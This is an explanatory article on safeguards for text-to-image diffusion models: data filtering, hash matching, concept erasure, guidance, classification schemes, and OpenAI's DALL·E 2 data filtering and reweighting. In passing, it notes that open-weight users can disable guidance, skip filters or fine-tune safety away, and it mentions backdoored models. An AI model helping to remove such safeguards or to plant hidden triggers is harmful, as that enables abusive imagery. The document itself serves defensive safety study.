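# Data-side and model-side safeguards for text-to-image diffusion models

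## How a text-to-image model is trained and run

A text-to-image model is a system of neural networks that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Safety researchers have studied diffusion models more than any other kind. These models learn to make pictures by learning to remove noise from them. Developers train them on very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the web. A model that can draw nearly anything in such a collection can also draw things its developer does not want.

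The most serious of these is sexual imagery of children, or CSAM (child sexual abuse material), which many countries outlaw even when it is made without a camera. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual pictures of a real, recognisable person who has not agreed to them. Other explicit or violent pictures that show no real person are mostly lawful, and developers restrict them as a matter of policy. Such content is usually labelled NSFW ("not safe for work"), a category in which *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) includes nudity, graphic violence and hate symbols. Models can also produce copies, such as near-duplicates of training images, protected characters and imitations of a particular artist's style. A classifier can recognise nudity in a picture, but it cannot determine whether the person consented or whether a licence covers a protected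 character.

Developers add safeguards by changing the training data or by changing the trained model and how it generates images, and they usually use separate filters on prompts and finished images as well.

### The three parts of a model

*Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) describes the standard parts of a text-to-image model. A text encoder, which is a language model, turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word or piece of a word. To generate an image, a denoising network takes a noisy picture and these vectors and estimates which part of the picture is noise. An image autoencoder converts between pixels and a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, so the denoising network never has to work on the full-size image.

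Developers usually train the denoising network from scratch while keeping the text encoder and autoencoder frozen, meaning that their weights don't change. The text encoder is one that someone has already trained, and developers either train the autoencoder beforehand or reuse an existing one. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* describes the model used in much of the safeguard research. Its text encoder is CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and its denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks the image representation and then enlarges it again. The autoencoder reduces a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values each, to a 64 by 64 grid with four values per cell, which is 48 times fewer numbers.

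There are exceptions. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). They trained the text encoder jointly with the denoising network, but trained the autoencoder once and reused it across models. Black Forest Labs (2025), a German developer, likewise built one new autoencoder for its whole FLUX.2 family. The Chinese model Qwen-Image-2.0 pairs a new autoencoder with a frozen encoder that reads both text and images, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026).

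A borrowed text encoder learned what "nude" means, or who a celebrity is, from its own training data, so filtering the image model's training pictures does not change what the encoder learned. A change to one encoder can also carry over to other models that use it. Abdulrahman and colleagues trained an add-on for the encoder of one Stable Diffusion model and moved it to two larger or differently built models without retraining.

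### Learning to remove noise

One step of training goes as follows. The autoencoder compresses an image to its latent z, and the text encoder turns the caption into vectors c. The training program draws random noise ε and a noise level t, and mixes picture and noise:

zₜ = aₜ · z + bₜ · ε

As t rises, aₜ shrinks and bₜ grows, until hardly anything of the picture remains. The denoising network receives zₜ, t and c and makes a guess ε̂ at the noise. Its error is the squared distance between guess and truth,

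loss = ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

and the program nudges the weights to make that error smaller. Nothing in the loss distinguishes permitted from forbidden pictures. The network picks up whatever links between captions and shapes help it guess the noise.

Generation reverses the process, starting from a latent of pure noise. The network estimates the noise, and a sampling procedure removes part of it. These two steps repeat, typically a few dozen times, before the autoencoder decodes the result into pixels. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt yields a different picture on each run, so a single harmless picture is weak evidence that the prompt is harmless.

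In Stable Diffusion, the prompt steers this process through cross-attention layers. Each location in the picture produces a query vector Q, and each piece of the prompt produces a key K and a value V. The layer computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V, where d is the length of the key vectors, so each location takes in the values of the prompt pieces whose keys match its query. The matrices that produce K and V act only on the text, so they are an obvious place to edit how a word affects the picture.

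Newer models, such as the one in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), train by flow matching. The noisy latent is a straight-line mix (1 − t) · z + t · ε, and the network predicts the velocity ε − z, which points from picture to noise. Generation follows this direction in reverse. These models also replace the U-Net with a transformer that processes pieces of text and image in one sequence, so that information flows both ways between them.

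### Classifier-free guidance

A network trained this way tends to follow the prompt only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022) addressed this without a second network in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They randomly dropped the caption from a small share of training examples, so that one network learned to predict noise with and without a caption. CompVis dropped 10 per cent of captions in the later versions of Stable Diffusion v1, and the Qwen Team used the same rate in 2026.

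At generation time the sampler asks for both predictions at every step and combines them. In the form that Kim and Qi (2025) give in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, with s for the guidance scale and ∅ for an empty prompt:

guided prediction = ε̂(zₜ, ∅) + s · (ε̂(zₜ, c) − ε̂(zₜ, ∅))

(Ho and Salimans write the same thing as (1 + w) times the conditional prediction minus w times the unconditional one, with s = 1 + w.)

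The unconditional prediction ε̂(zₜ, ∅) points towards any plausible picture, while the conditional prediction ε̂(zₜ, c) points towards one that fits the prompt. The difference between them is what the prompt contributes, and s sets how strongly to apply it. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at s = 1 the sampler uses the conditional prediction unchanged. Above 1 the sampler goes past the conditional prediction, which the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes as actively moving away from the unguided prediction. This makes the pictures fit the prompt better but vary less. CompVis's sample code sets s to 7.5. If the network predicts 0.2 for some number in the latent without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the guided value is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95.

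Some safeguards use the same arithmetic to push a picture away from unwanted content. They need a sampler that computes the separate predictions. But some recent models, including FLUX.2 [dev], have undergone guidance distillation, which is further training that teaches the network to produce the guided prediction in a single pass.

### From data collection to use

Safeguards can act as early as data collection, the first step in building a model. For Qwen-Image-2.0, the Qwen Team ran eight filters in sequence before the first stage of training. Most remove poor-quality data, such as broken files, low-resolution images or mismatched captions. One removes duplicates, and another removes NSFW material. CompVis did not deduplicate the training data for Stable Diffusion v1 and acknowledged in the model card that the model had to some degree memorised images that occur repeatedly in that data.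 CompVis also warned there that the underlying dataset, LAION-5B, contains adult material.

Pre-training comes next and uses most of the computation. Qwen-Image-2.0 went through 700,000 steps at low resolution and another 250,000 at increasing resolution. CompVis reports that Stable Diffusion v1 took 150,000 hours of A100 processor time. A developer who finds a flaw in the data after pre-training has to repeat much of that work or repair the finished model.

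Developers mostly repair a trained model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a variant that needs less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices instead (*LoRA*, 2021). Developers also routinely fine-tune for quality. For Qwen, this supervised stage took about 10,000 training steps, roughly 1% of the total, and was followed by reinforcement learning on human preferences and a distillation that cut generation from 40 steps to 4. Safety training happens during the same period. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes several rounds of fine-tuning to suppress chosen concepts, with outside testers probing early, intermediate and final versions.

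At release, the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which licence to use, and which tools to provide with the model. During use, a service can check the prompt, alter the sampling procedure, check the finished image, and watch for patterns of abuse. Developers can also use failures from live use to improve training. The Qwen Team collects these failures and addresses some with new pre-training data and others with reinforcement learning. Its system is meant to improve quality, but a developer could use a similar one for safety failures.

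### Open weights and who controls the later stages

Users of a closed model send prompts to the developer's service and get pictures back. The developer runs the sampling code and the filters, and can change either quickly. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Whoever downloads a copy decides whether to run a filter, which sampling procedure to use and whether to fine-tune the model further.

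Black Forest Labs publishes both hosted and downloadable models. On its hosted FLUX.2 [pro], it applies its own and third-party filters to text prompts, uploaded images and outputs. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]* model card, the company provides filters for this downloadable model in the code repository, and the licence requires users to run them or review images by hand. The company reserves the right to check known deployers at random, but it can enforce the licence only against people it can find. The model card page lists 16 adapters and 19 fine-tuned versions built on the model. Black Forest Labs concedes that there is no way to withdraw every copy of released weights once someone discovers a weakness in them.

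Training determines what a model's weights contain, and every downloaded copy has the same weights. This is why developers of open models invest in data filtering and safety fine-tuning, although a determined user can counteract both with further fine-tuning.

### The standard measures

A filter, whether it screens training images or generated ones, can miss unsafe images and flag harmless ones. Its detection rate is the share of unsafe images that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless images that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an image raises both rates. Suppose a developer screens a billion training images, of which one in a thousand is unsafe, with a filter that has a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The filter removes 950,000 unsafe images and misses 50,000. It also removes almost ten million harmless ones.

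The main safety measure for the whole model is the unsafe output rate, which is the share of images generated from a stated set of prompts that a stated judge flags as unsafe. Kim and Qi write it as an average over N prompts, counting 1 when a classifier finds the unwanted concept in the image and 0 otherwise. They call it the "Erasure Success Rate", although a lower value means more successful erasure. A common prompt set for NSFW content is I2P, which has 4,703 prompts from real users. Researchers also test prompts written to defeat the safeguards, which can give a very different rate for the same model.

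The judge's errors affect the measured rate of unsafe images. If 1 per cent of a model's images are unsafe, and the judge detects 90 per cent of those but also flags 2 per cent of the safe images, the measured rate is 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 2.9 per cent, and more than two thirds of the flags are wrong. When unsafe images are this rare, a measured difference between two safeguards can mostly reflect false positives. Human judges help where the category depends on context. Black Forest Labs had people label the outputs of roughly 3,800 prompts, and for NCII they considered both undress and whether the person was still identifiable.

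A model that produces only grey squares has a perfect unsafe output rate, so researchers also measure what a safeguard costs in ordinary use. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, comes from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. It passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through an image-recognition network, summarises each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of the network's features, and computes the distance between the two summaries:

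FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID is better. The FID rose steadily when Heusel and colleagues added increasing amounts of blur, noise or black rectangles to images. It is calculated over whole sets of images, so it cannot be used to judge a single picture, and it does not take prompts into account.

The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to grade captions for existing images, and image-generation researchers use it to grade generated images against their prompts. CLIP converts the text and the image into one vector each. The score is 2.5 · max(cos(text, image), 0), averaged over all pairs, and higher is better. The factor 2.5 stretches the scale to roughly 0 to 1, since the cosines rarely exceed 0.4 in practice. Many papers omit it or multiply by 100 instead, so scores from different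 papers are often not comparable. Researchers who erase concepts from a model commonly compute FID and CLIP score before and after the change, using everyday captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. Stable scores on these captions are weak evidence that neighbouring concepts are intact, because a model that has lost one painter's style may imitate other painters less well while its pictures of kitchens and buses stay the same.

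## What makes a safeguard data-side or model-side

Most safeguards can be classified by what the developer changes and when. The developer may change the training examples, the model's weights, its sampling procedure, or something outside the model. The change may happen before the model has learned the unwanted content, afterward, or only during image generation.

A data-side safeguard changes the examples a model learns from. A model-side safeguard changes the model's weights, components or sampling procedure to stop certain outputs. A system-level filter checks the prompt or the finished image without changing the model, so it belongs to neither kind.

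The timing matters because all training changes weights. Suppose one developer deletes nude photographs from a dataset and trains a model from scratch, while another fine-tunes a finished model on selected pictures of clothed people. Both choose training examples and end up with new weights. Deleting the photographs is data-side because the new model never learns from them. The fine-tuning is model-side because it starts from weights that already encode nudity and is meant to change what they produce.

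The classification also depends on where the model begins and ends. A program that rewords a prompt before it reaches the text encoder works outside the model, whereas one that alters the encoder's output vectors works inside it.

The main methods sort as follows:

| Method | What the developer changes | When | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, deduplicating or rebalancing training images | Examples | Before training | Data-side |
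| Rewriting captions or adding synthetic images | Examples | Before training | Data-side |
| Fine-tuning the denoising network away from a concept (ESD) | Weights | After pre-training | Model-side |
| Calculating new cross-attention matrices directly (UCE) | Weights | After pre-training | Model-side |
| Switching off neurons that respond to a concept (ConceptPrune) | Weights | After pre-training | Model-side |
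| Fine-tuning on pairs of safe and unsafe images | Weights | After pre-training | Model-side |
| Retraining the text encoder (Safe-CLIP) | Weights of one component | After pre-training | Model-side |
| Adding safety modules to the denoising network (AlignGuard) | Components | After pre-training | Model-side |
| Adjusting the prompt's vectors (SAFREE) | Sampling procedure | During generation | Model-side |
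| Steering the noise predictions (Safe Latent Diffusion) | Sampling procedure | During generation | Model-side |
| Blocking or rewriting prompts | Nothing in the model | Before generation | System-level filter |
| Checking finished images | Nothing in the model | After generation | System-level filter |

Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE count as model-side because they change the computation that produces the picture, although neither changes any weights. Safe Latent Diffusion steers the noise predictions away from unsafe content. *DTVI* (2026) describes SAFREE as suppressing harmful meanings in the prompt's vectors and then weakening some features of the latent. An image checker only decides whether the user sees the picture, without changing how it is produced. According to *SPOT* (2026), AlignGuard learns a separate module for each category of unwanted content and inserts it into the denoising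 network, so it changes the model's components.

### How researchers classify safeguards

Researchers have not settled on one classification, and they use some of the same terms for different things. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) divides safeguards into external, internal and black-box ones. External safeguards check prompts and images independently of the model's parameters. Internal safeguards change those parameters or the features the model computes from them. Black-box safeguards are inside closed services, where outsiders cannot examine them. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats dataset cleaning, parameter fine-tuning and post-hoc correction as three forms of concept erasure. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept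 Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes retraining, filtering and concept erasure. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) has four classes: dataset curation, trigger detection, model fine-tuning and post-generation content moderation.

The same three safeguards land in quite different places:

| Classification | Filtering the training data | Guidance during generation | Checking the prompt |
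|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | No class | Internal | External |
| Chen and colleagues | Dataset cleaning | Post-hoc correction | No class |
| Yin and colleagues | Retraining | Concept erasure | Filtering |
| Yang and colleagues | Dataset curation | Model fine-tuning | Post-generation moderation |

Like Zhang and colleagues, two 2026 papers leave out training data when they classify safeguards. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* divides safeguards into training-based methods, which change weights, and training-free methods, which steer generation. *InGuard* separates detection from "enhancement", meaning methods that produce a safe picture even from a risky prompt, and splits enhancement into training-time and inference-time approaches (inference is the use of a trained model). In these papers, "training" means further training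 of a finished model. That suits researchers who start from a downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion, since they can no longer choose its training data. A developer planning a new model can still choose the data, but these schemes don't include that option.

Chen and colleagues include data, and their classification makes clear what each method requires. Dataset cleaning requires clean image-caption pairs and training the full model. ESD requires only a text description of the concept and trains part of the denoising network. Guidance requires the same description but no training. Grouping these methods under "concept erasure" also makes it natural to test them on the same prompts.

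Erasing a concept implies that the model had already learned it. Chen and colleagues' examples of cleaning the training data are GLIDE, an early OpenAI model whose developers removed every training image containing people, and Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers used a classifier to filter out NSFW images. If a tester gets a nude picture out of an edited model, the edit likely didn't remove everything the model had learned about nudity. If the model was trained on filtered data, the cause may be images that the classifier missed, or a new combination of permitted content.

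Guidance is even harder to classify. Yin and colleagues introduce concept erasure as a direct change to the model's internal knowledge, yet they include methods that steer the noise predictions without changing any weights. Guidance suppresses the capability to generate inappropriate content only while it is switched on, and Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone with access to an open-source model can easily switch it off. Yang and colleagues nevertheless list guidance under fine-tuning and write that it eliminates this capability. Chen and colleagues group guidance with the safety checker in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which turns explicit pictures black. Neither needs training, so the grouping is useful to a developer with little compute, but it obscures the fact that guidance gives the user a different picture instead of a black one.

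The word "filtering" is also confusing. Yin and colleagues use it for blocking prompts and checking outputs, but put deleting bad training images under "retraining", a label that emphasizes the resources required. Yang and colleagues use "post-generation" for content moderation in general, including tools that reject a prompt before the model generates an image. They also place SafeGen there, although *DTVI* describes it as an edit to the model's self-attention layers. Their trigger detection class mainly covers backdoors, where someone trains a model to misbehave whenever a hidden signal appears in its input. Grouping defences by threat draws attention to a danger that is easy to overlook, but does not show which part of the system each defence changes.

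Zhang and colleagues' black-box class depends on what an outsider can see. This matters to someone testing a system's defences, but a closed service may combine every kind of safeguard. One of their black-box examples is DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image model. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI claims to have filtered unsafe content out of the training process, and it also trained separate classifiers for categories such as pornography and violence.

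### Borderline cases

Fine-tuning on a curated dataset seems to be both data-side and model-side. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) used it to try to stop models from writing slurs and sexual words inside pictures, for instance on a sign. They collected 437 offensive words and had GPT-4 suggest a harmless word of similar meaning for each. They inserted the words into 218 prompt templates, using 337 of the word pairs for training, which gave 73,466 prompt pairs, and the other 100 for testing.

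For each training prompt, the model first drew the picture with the offensive word. The researchers then had it draw the picture again with the harmless word, reusing internal values from the first run, so that the two images were nearly identical apart from the lettering. During fine-tuning, the network received the offensive prompt x and a noisy version of the offensive image, but its target was the harmless image:

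loss = ‖w(t) · (f(I_offensive(t), t, φ(x)) − I_harmless)‖²

Here f is the network's estimate of the clean image, φ(x) is the encoded prompt, and w(t) gives more weight to the noise levels where the lettering is clearest. This loss trains the network to replace the picture that went in with another, rather than to recover it as in ordinary training. The researchers trained only small LoRA matrices in the attention layers that render text.

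This method is model-side because the researchers added a training run to stop the model from writing offensive words it could already write. One of their control experiments supports this classification, since the choice of weights to change made a large difference to how well the method worked. They measured the number of character edits between the requested word and the closest text in the image, so a higher number for offensive words means better suppression. On Stable Diffusion 3, the number rose by 3.63 when they changed only the text-rendering layers, but by only 0.49 when they applied the method to all the joint attention layers.

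The method also damaged ordinary lettering. For harmless words on Stable Diffusion 3, the edit distance rose from 2.27 to 4.34. In a user study, recognition of offensive words fell from about 79 to 27 per cent, but recognition of harmless words also fell, from 83 to 55 per cent. This is a serious loss for someone making a poster, though Kumar and colleagues describe the harmless text as preserved.

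In preference optimisation, each pair consists of two images for the same prompt, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred image more likely relative to the rejected one. If the preferred image is safe and the rejected one unsafe, this is also model-side, since the training corrects a model that can already produce unsafe images. Model-side is still the better description when a developer already runs preference optimisation for quality and adds some safety pairs, because those pairs teach a trained model to avoid something. This case is less clear, though, since one could also call it a change to the examples of an existing training stage. Deleting nude photographs from a fine-tuning set, by contrast, is data-side, but only for that stage. It stops the fine-tuning from teaching the model more about nudity but does not remove what the model learned in pre-training.

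A safer text encoder can be either a data-side or a model-side safeguard. Safe-CLIP fine-tunes an existing CLIP encoder on pairs of unsafe and harmless prompts, so that the vectors for unsafe prompts move towards safe ones. Yin and colleagues also retrain the encoder, which takes four minutes per concept. Both methods are model-side, because the encoder is part of the image model and had already learned the unwanted meanings. Training a new encoder from scratch on text without sexual content would be a data-side safeguard for the encoder.

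Changing the encoder can affect harmless content almost as much as harmful content. When Kumar and colleagues tried Safe-CLIP on lettering, the edit distance rose by 2.87 for offensive words and 2.65 for harmless ones. Fine-tuning the CLIP encoder with their own method consistently did worse than changing the denoising network.

Rewriting captions before training is data-side even if every picture stays in the dataset. For example, a developer might delete an artist's name from the captions. The network would still learn from the paintings, but it would have less opportunity to connect the style with the name. Adding synthetic pictures to the pre-training set is also data-side, but model-side methods can use synthetic pictures too. Kumar and colleagues' training images were all synthetic, and their method is model-side because of when and how they used them.

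Prompt and output filters are neither data-side nor model-side safeguards, even when they read the model's internal values. *AEIOU* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a prompt detector that uses the hidden states of the image model's own text encoder. In each of the encoder's attention heads, the detector finds the direction that best represents unsafe meaning, and it blocks prompts that lie too far along these directions. Wang and colleagues report over 95 per cent accuracy on all their datasets. The detector does not change the model's internal values, so a prompt that passes produces the same picture as without the detector.

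A prompt filter also differs from a model-side safeguard in that it judges the prompt, while the model-side safeguard tries to change the images the model generates. Chen and colleagues had experts label 8,015 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had generated from four sets of prompts. An automatic scorer rated every prompt in the set from the message board 4chan above 0.8 for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 23 per cent of the resulting images were unsafe. In another set, built from templates, only about a tenth of the prompts scored 0.5 or higher, yet 76 per cent of the images were unsafe. Many of the 4chan prompts were opinions that gave the model little to draw, while a mildly worded prompt can still describe an unsafe scene.

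Checking the finished image avoids this problem but still produces errors. Kumar and colleagues tested a filter that reads the text in an image and then classifies it. It caught 91 per cent of offensive images from the model FLUX but only 50 per cent of those from SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, partly because the classifier missed misspelled words that people could still read. They chose to change the model's weights mainly because users of open-weight models can skip any filter.

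### Removing examples and preventing outputs

The terms data-side and model-side describe what a developer does, not what the developer wants to achieve. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024; a version appeared at NeurIPS 2025) distinguishes two goals that researchers often conflate. Removal means ensuring that specific training examples have no influence on a model's weights. Suppression means making a model less likely to output specific content, whatever its weights encode.

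The straightforward way to achieve removal is to delete the examples and train a new model from scratch. Researchers often call this the "gold standard" of machine unlearning, the field that tries to make models forget parts of their training data. Developers can't find a single example in a finished model's weights and delete it like a database record. Some methods use less compute by retraining only part of a model and still guarantee removal, but they generally work only if the developer planned for them before the original training. Suppression usually takes less compute, since a developer can fine-tune or edit the existing model, or add filters around it. Bogen and colleagues note that these techniques have more in common with ordinary safety training than with forgetting.

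Bogen and colleagues also distinguish observed from latent information. Observed information is what the developer shows the model during training, such as a photograph, a group of photographs or a detail within one. Latent information is not in the training data as such, but someone can draw it out of the model because of the patterns it has learned. For instance, a model trained on many phone numbers might produce a particular number that the developer had deleted from its training data. The researchers call more complex combinations, such as Cubism or Spiderman, "higher-order concepts", and concede that they cannot say exactly where latent information becomes complex enough to count as one.

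Deleting examples directly affects only observed information. Suppose a developer deletes every copyrighted image of Spiderman from the dataset and retrains the model. Those images no longer influence the weights, but the model could still draw a figure that a US court would find "substantially similar" to the copyrighted character, because the dataset may still contain photographs of people in Spiderman costumes and the model may also generalise from other material.

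The developer could go further and delete everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. That might well stop the model from drawing Spiderman, but it would also ruin the model for most other purposes. Between these extremes, the developer has to decide what counts as Spiderman, and no set of images corresponds exactly to the concept. The same difficulty arises when someone asks a developer to delete pictures of them, since it is unclear whether the request should cover family photographs or pictures where they appear only in the background.

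Bogen and colleagues support the argument with CommonCanvas, a real model trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. The dataset contains no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it does include personal photographs in which he appears, for instance from Disney World. The model draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse when prompted. This is good evidence that a deletion rule based on licences can miss a character. It is weaker evidence about latent information, because it does not show how well a model can assemble a character that is entirely absent from its training images.

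Suppression has the opposite gap. After a successful edit, a model might never draw Spiderman in any test, but the copyrighted images would still have shaped its weights. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman also has to recognise him, so the system still contains information about him even if the image model no longer does. Facebook faced a version of this problem when it asked users to upload the non-consensual intimate images they wanted blocked, so that it could identify copies.

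Which goal matters depends on the reason for the safeguard. Someone who asks a company to delete their photographs under European data protection law may object to the use of the pictures without consent, whatever the model outputs. Suppression does not address that objection. But in a 2019 case about Google's search results, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that hiding results from users in member states could be enough, without requiring Google to delete the underlying data. For child sexual abuse imagery, Bogen and colleagues write that removal may be necessary but is not sufficient.

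Data-side safeguards correspond only roughly to removal, and model-side safeguards only roughly to suppression. Filtering a dataset before training removes the influence of the images the filter catches, but not of the images it misses or of the data that a borrowed text encoder was trained on. Deduplication keeps one copy of each image, recaptioning keeps all the images, and rebalancing may change only how often each image appears in training. All of these methods are data-side, but developers often use them for suppression because they care about what the model will generate.

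Some model-side methods alter the weights of a trained model to remove the influence of specific training examples. They come with a proof that, under certain assumptions, the result resembles a model retrained without those examples. Nearly all of these methods are designed for classifiers and do not carry over easily to generators.

Other model-side methods suppress content by training on more of it. Two of the erasure methods that Chen and colleagues tested, MACE and SalUn, use unsafe images to find the parts of the model to change. Kumar and colleagues made thousands of pictures with offensive words and trained on them, which added to the offensive material the model had learned from.

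## How training data is filtered and rebalanced

A training set of several hundred million pictures is too large for people to check, so developers filter it with software and use human reviewers mainly to train and test that software. They start with a written content policy and remove files already known to be illegal. A classifier then scores the remaining pictures, and developers remove those that score above a chosen threshold. Before training the model, they also thin out near-duplicates and correct any imbalance the filtering caused.

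### Content policies and known files

The policy must define what counts as a violation before anyone can label examples for a classifier. A ban on nudity, for instance, could cover a Renaissance painting, a medical photograph or a beach photo. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, advises developers in its white paper *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) to write down which training data they allow and to avoid sources known to carry abuse material. Some developers exclude whole websites. Portnoff and Simpson report in *Safety by Design* (2025) that the French company Mistral AI excludes domains associated with illegal content.

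Developers use hashes to find known abuse images in datasets. A hash is a short code, computed from a file, that identifies the file like a fingerprint. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of images they have identified as abuse material, so a developer can check a dataset against a list without looking at the pictures. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, had more than 2.7 million hashes on its list in March 2025, according to its *IWF and Black Forest Labs join forces to combat harmful AI-generated content* (2025).

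A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays similar when someone resizes or compresses the image. Neither type of hash can find an abuse image that nobody has reported yet.

In 2025 Amazon used hash matching to find hundreds of thousands of items of suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in data gathered for AI models in general, not only image generators, and removed them before training, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). An Amazon spokesperson said that the items matched known material and that about 99.97 per cent of the reports came from scanning "non-proprietary training data", according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. In 2024, Amazon and its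 subsidiaries made 64,195 reports, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), which also notes that not all such reports turn out to be CSAM. The number of reports also depends on how much data a company scans, so a developer that reports nothing may not have scanned its data.

### Choosing a threshold

Pictures that are on no list need a classifier. Suppose a dataset has 100 million images, of which 1 million are sexual, and the developer is choosing between two thresholds. The figures here are invented, but the pattern is typical:

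| | Remove above 0.5 | Remove above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images removed | 900,000 (90%) | 990,000 (99%) |
| Sexual images left in | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless images removed | 495,000 (0.5%) | 3,960,000 (4%) |
| Share of removed images that are harmless | 35% | 80% |

The lower threshold leaves a tenth as many sexual images in the dataset. It also removes almost 3.5 million more harmless images, or about 38 for each additional sexual image it catches. The better threshold depends on how much harm the remaining sexual images do and how much losing the harmless ones hurts the model's performance. A nudity classifier mostly errs on pictures that resemble nudity, such as those of swimmers, dancers and babies, so filtering removes more of these than pictures of bridges or bicycles.

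### How OpenAI filtered the data for DALL·E 2

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (June 2022) describes how the company filtered and rebalanced the training data for an image model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. OpenAI used two classifiers as filters, one for graphic violence and one for sexual content. For each category, it wrote a specification and collected a few hundred examples that fit it and a few hundred that did not. It then improved the classifiers through active learning, in which people label only the images most likely to improve the classifier.

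OpenAI looked for harmless images that the classifier wrongly flagged. It set the classifier's threshold low enough to catch nearly every unsafe image, then had people label the flagged images. Most of these were harmless, so the labellers did not have to look at much disturbing material. This method could not reveal unsafe images that the classifier missed.

To find unsafe images that the classifier tended to misjudge, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of it, each on a different part of the labelled images, and tested each version on the rest. The company then searched the unlabelled collection for similar-looking images and had people label them too.

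OpenAI ran the finished classifiers with a low threshold and removed roughly 5 per cent of the dataset. Most of the removed images did not violate its policy. The company accepted this because teaching the model more later, by fine-tuning it on new data, would be much easier than making it forget something.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained one version of GLIDE, an earlier model, on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, with otherwise identical settings. The filtered model generally produced less explicit or graphic content when asked for it. OpenAI did not publish how often either model produced such content, so the size of the reduction is unclear.

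### Correcting the skew

The comparison also showed that filtering could worsen gender imbalance. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men. OpenAI suggested that the original data might show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers themselves might be biased. Either would cause the filter to remove more pictures of women than of men.

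OpenAI checked this with captions, which the filters had not used. After filtering, the word "woman" appeared 14 per cent less often in the dataset and the word "man" 6 per cent less often.

The company corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its simplified example, half the pictures in a dataset show cats and half show dogs. A filter removes 50 per cent of the cats and 75 per cent of the dogs, so dogs make up a third of what remains. Counting the loss on every dog picture twice restores the balance.

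Real datasets have too many categories to do this by hand, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, with equal numbers drawn from each. The weight of an image x is

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

and the training program multiplies the usual loss by it. If the classifier gives an image an 80 per cent chance of coming from the unfiltered set, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In the example with the pets, dogs make up half of the unfiltered set and a third of the filtered one, so a dog picture gets a weight of (1/2) / (1/3) = 1.5. A cat picture gets (1/2) / (2/3) = 0.75, and each dog again counts twice as much as each cat.

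OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier for the reweighting, a linear one on top of a small CLIP model. A perfect classifier would have learned exactly which images the filter removes and given every surviving image the same weight, so the reweighting would have had no effect. A weaker one detects only that a broad category, such as pictures of women, has become rarer.

With the weights applied, the drop in how often "woman" appeared in captions shrank from 14 to 1 per cent, and "man" went from a 6 per cent drop to a 1 per cent rise. OpenAI also fine-tuned its filtered model with the weights, and the model then behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased prompts. OpenAI acknowledged that caption words are only a rough proxy for bias in the pictures. Reweighting also cannot bring back the variety of the deleted images, and it is designed only to restore the original balance,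 which already favoured male executives.

### Removing near-duplicates

OpenAI's earlier models sometimes reproduced training images almost exactly. To see how often, the company generated pictures for 50,000 captions from the training set, sorted them by similarity to the matching training images, and inspected the closest pairs by hand. It found a few hundred true copies, a rate below 1 per cent. Nearly all were simple vector graphics, and every one had near-duplicates in the training data. For example, the data might include the same drawing of a clock showing one, two and three o'clock.

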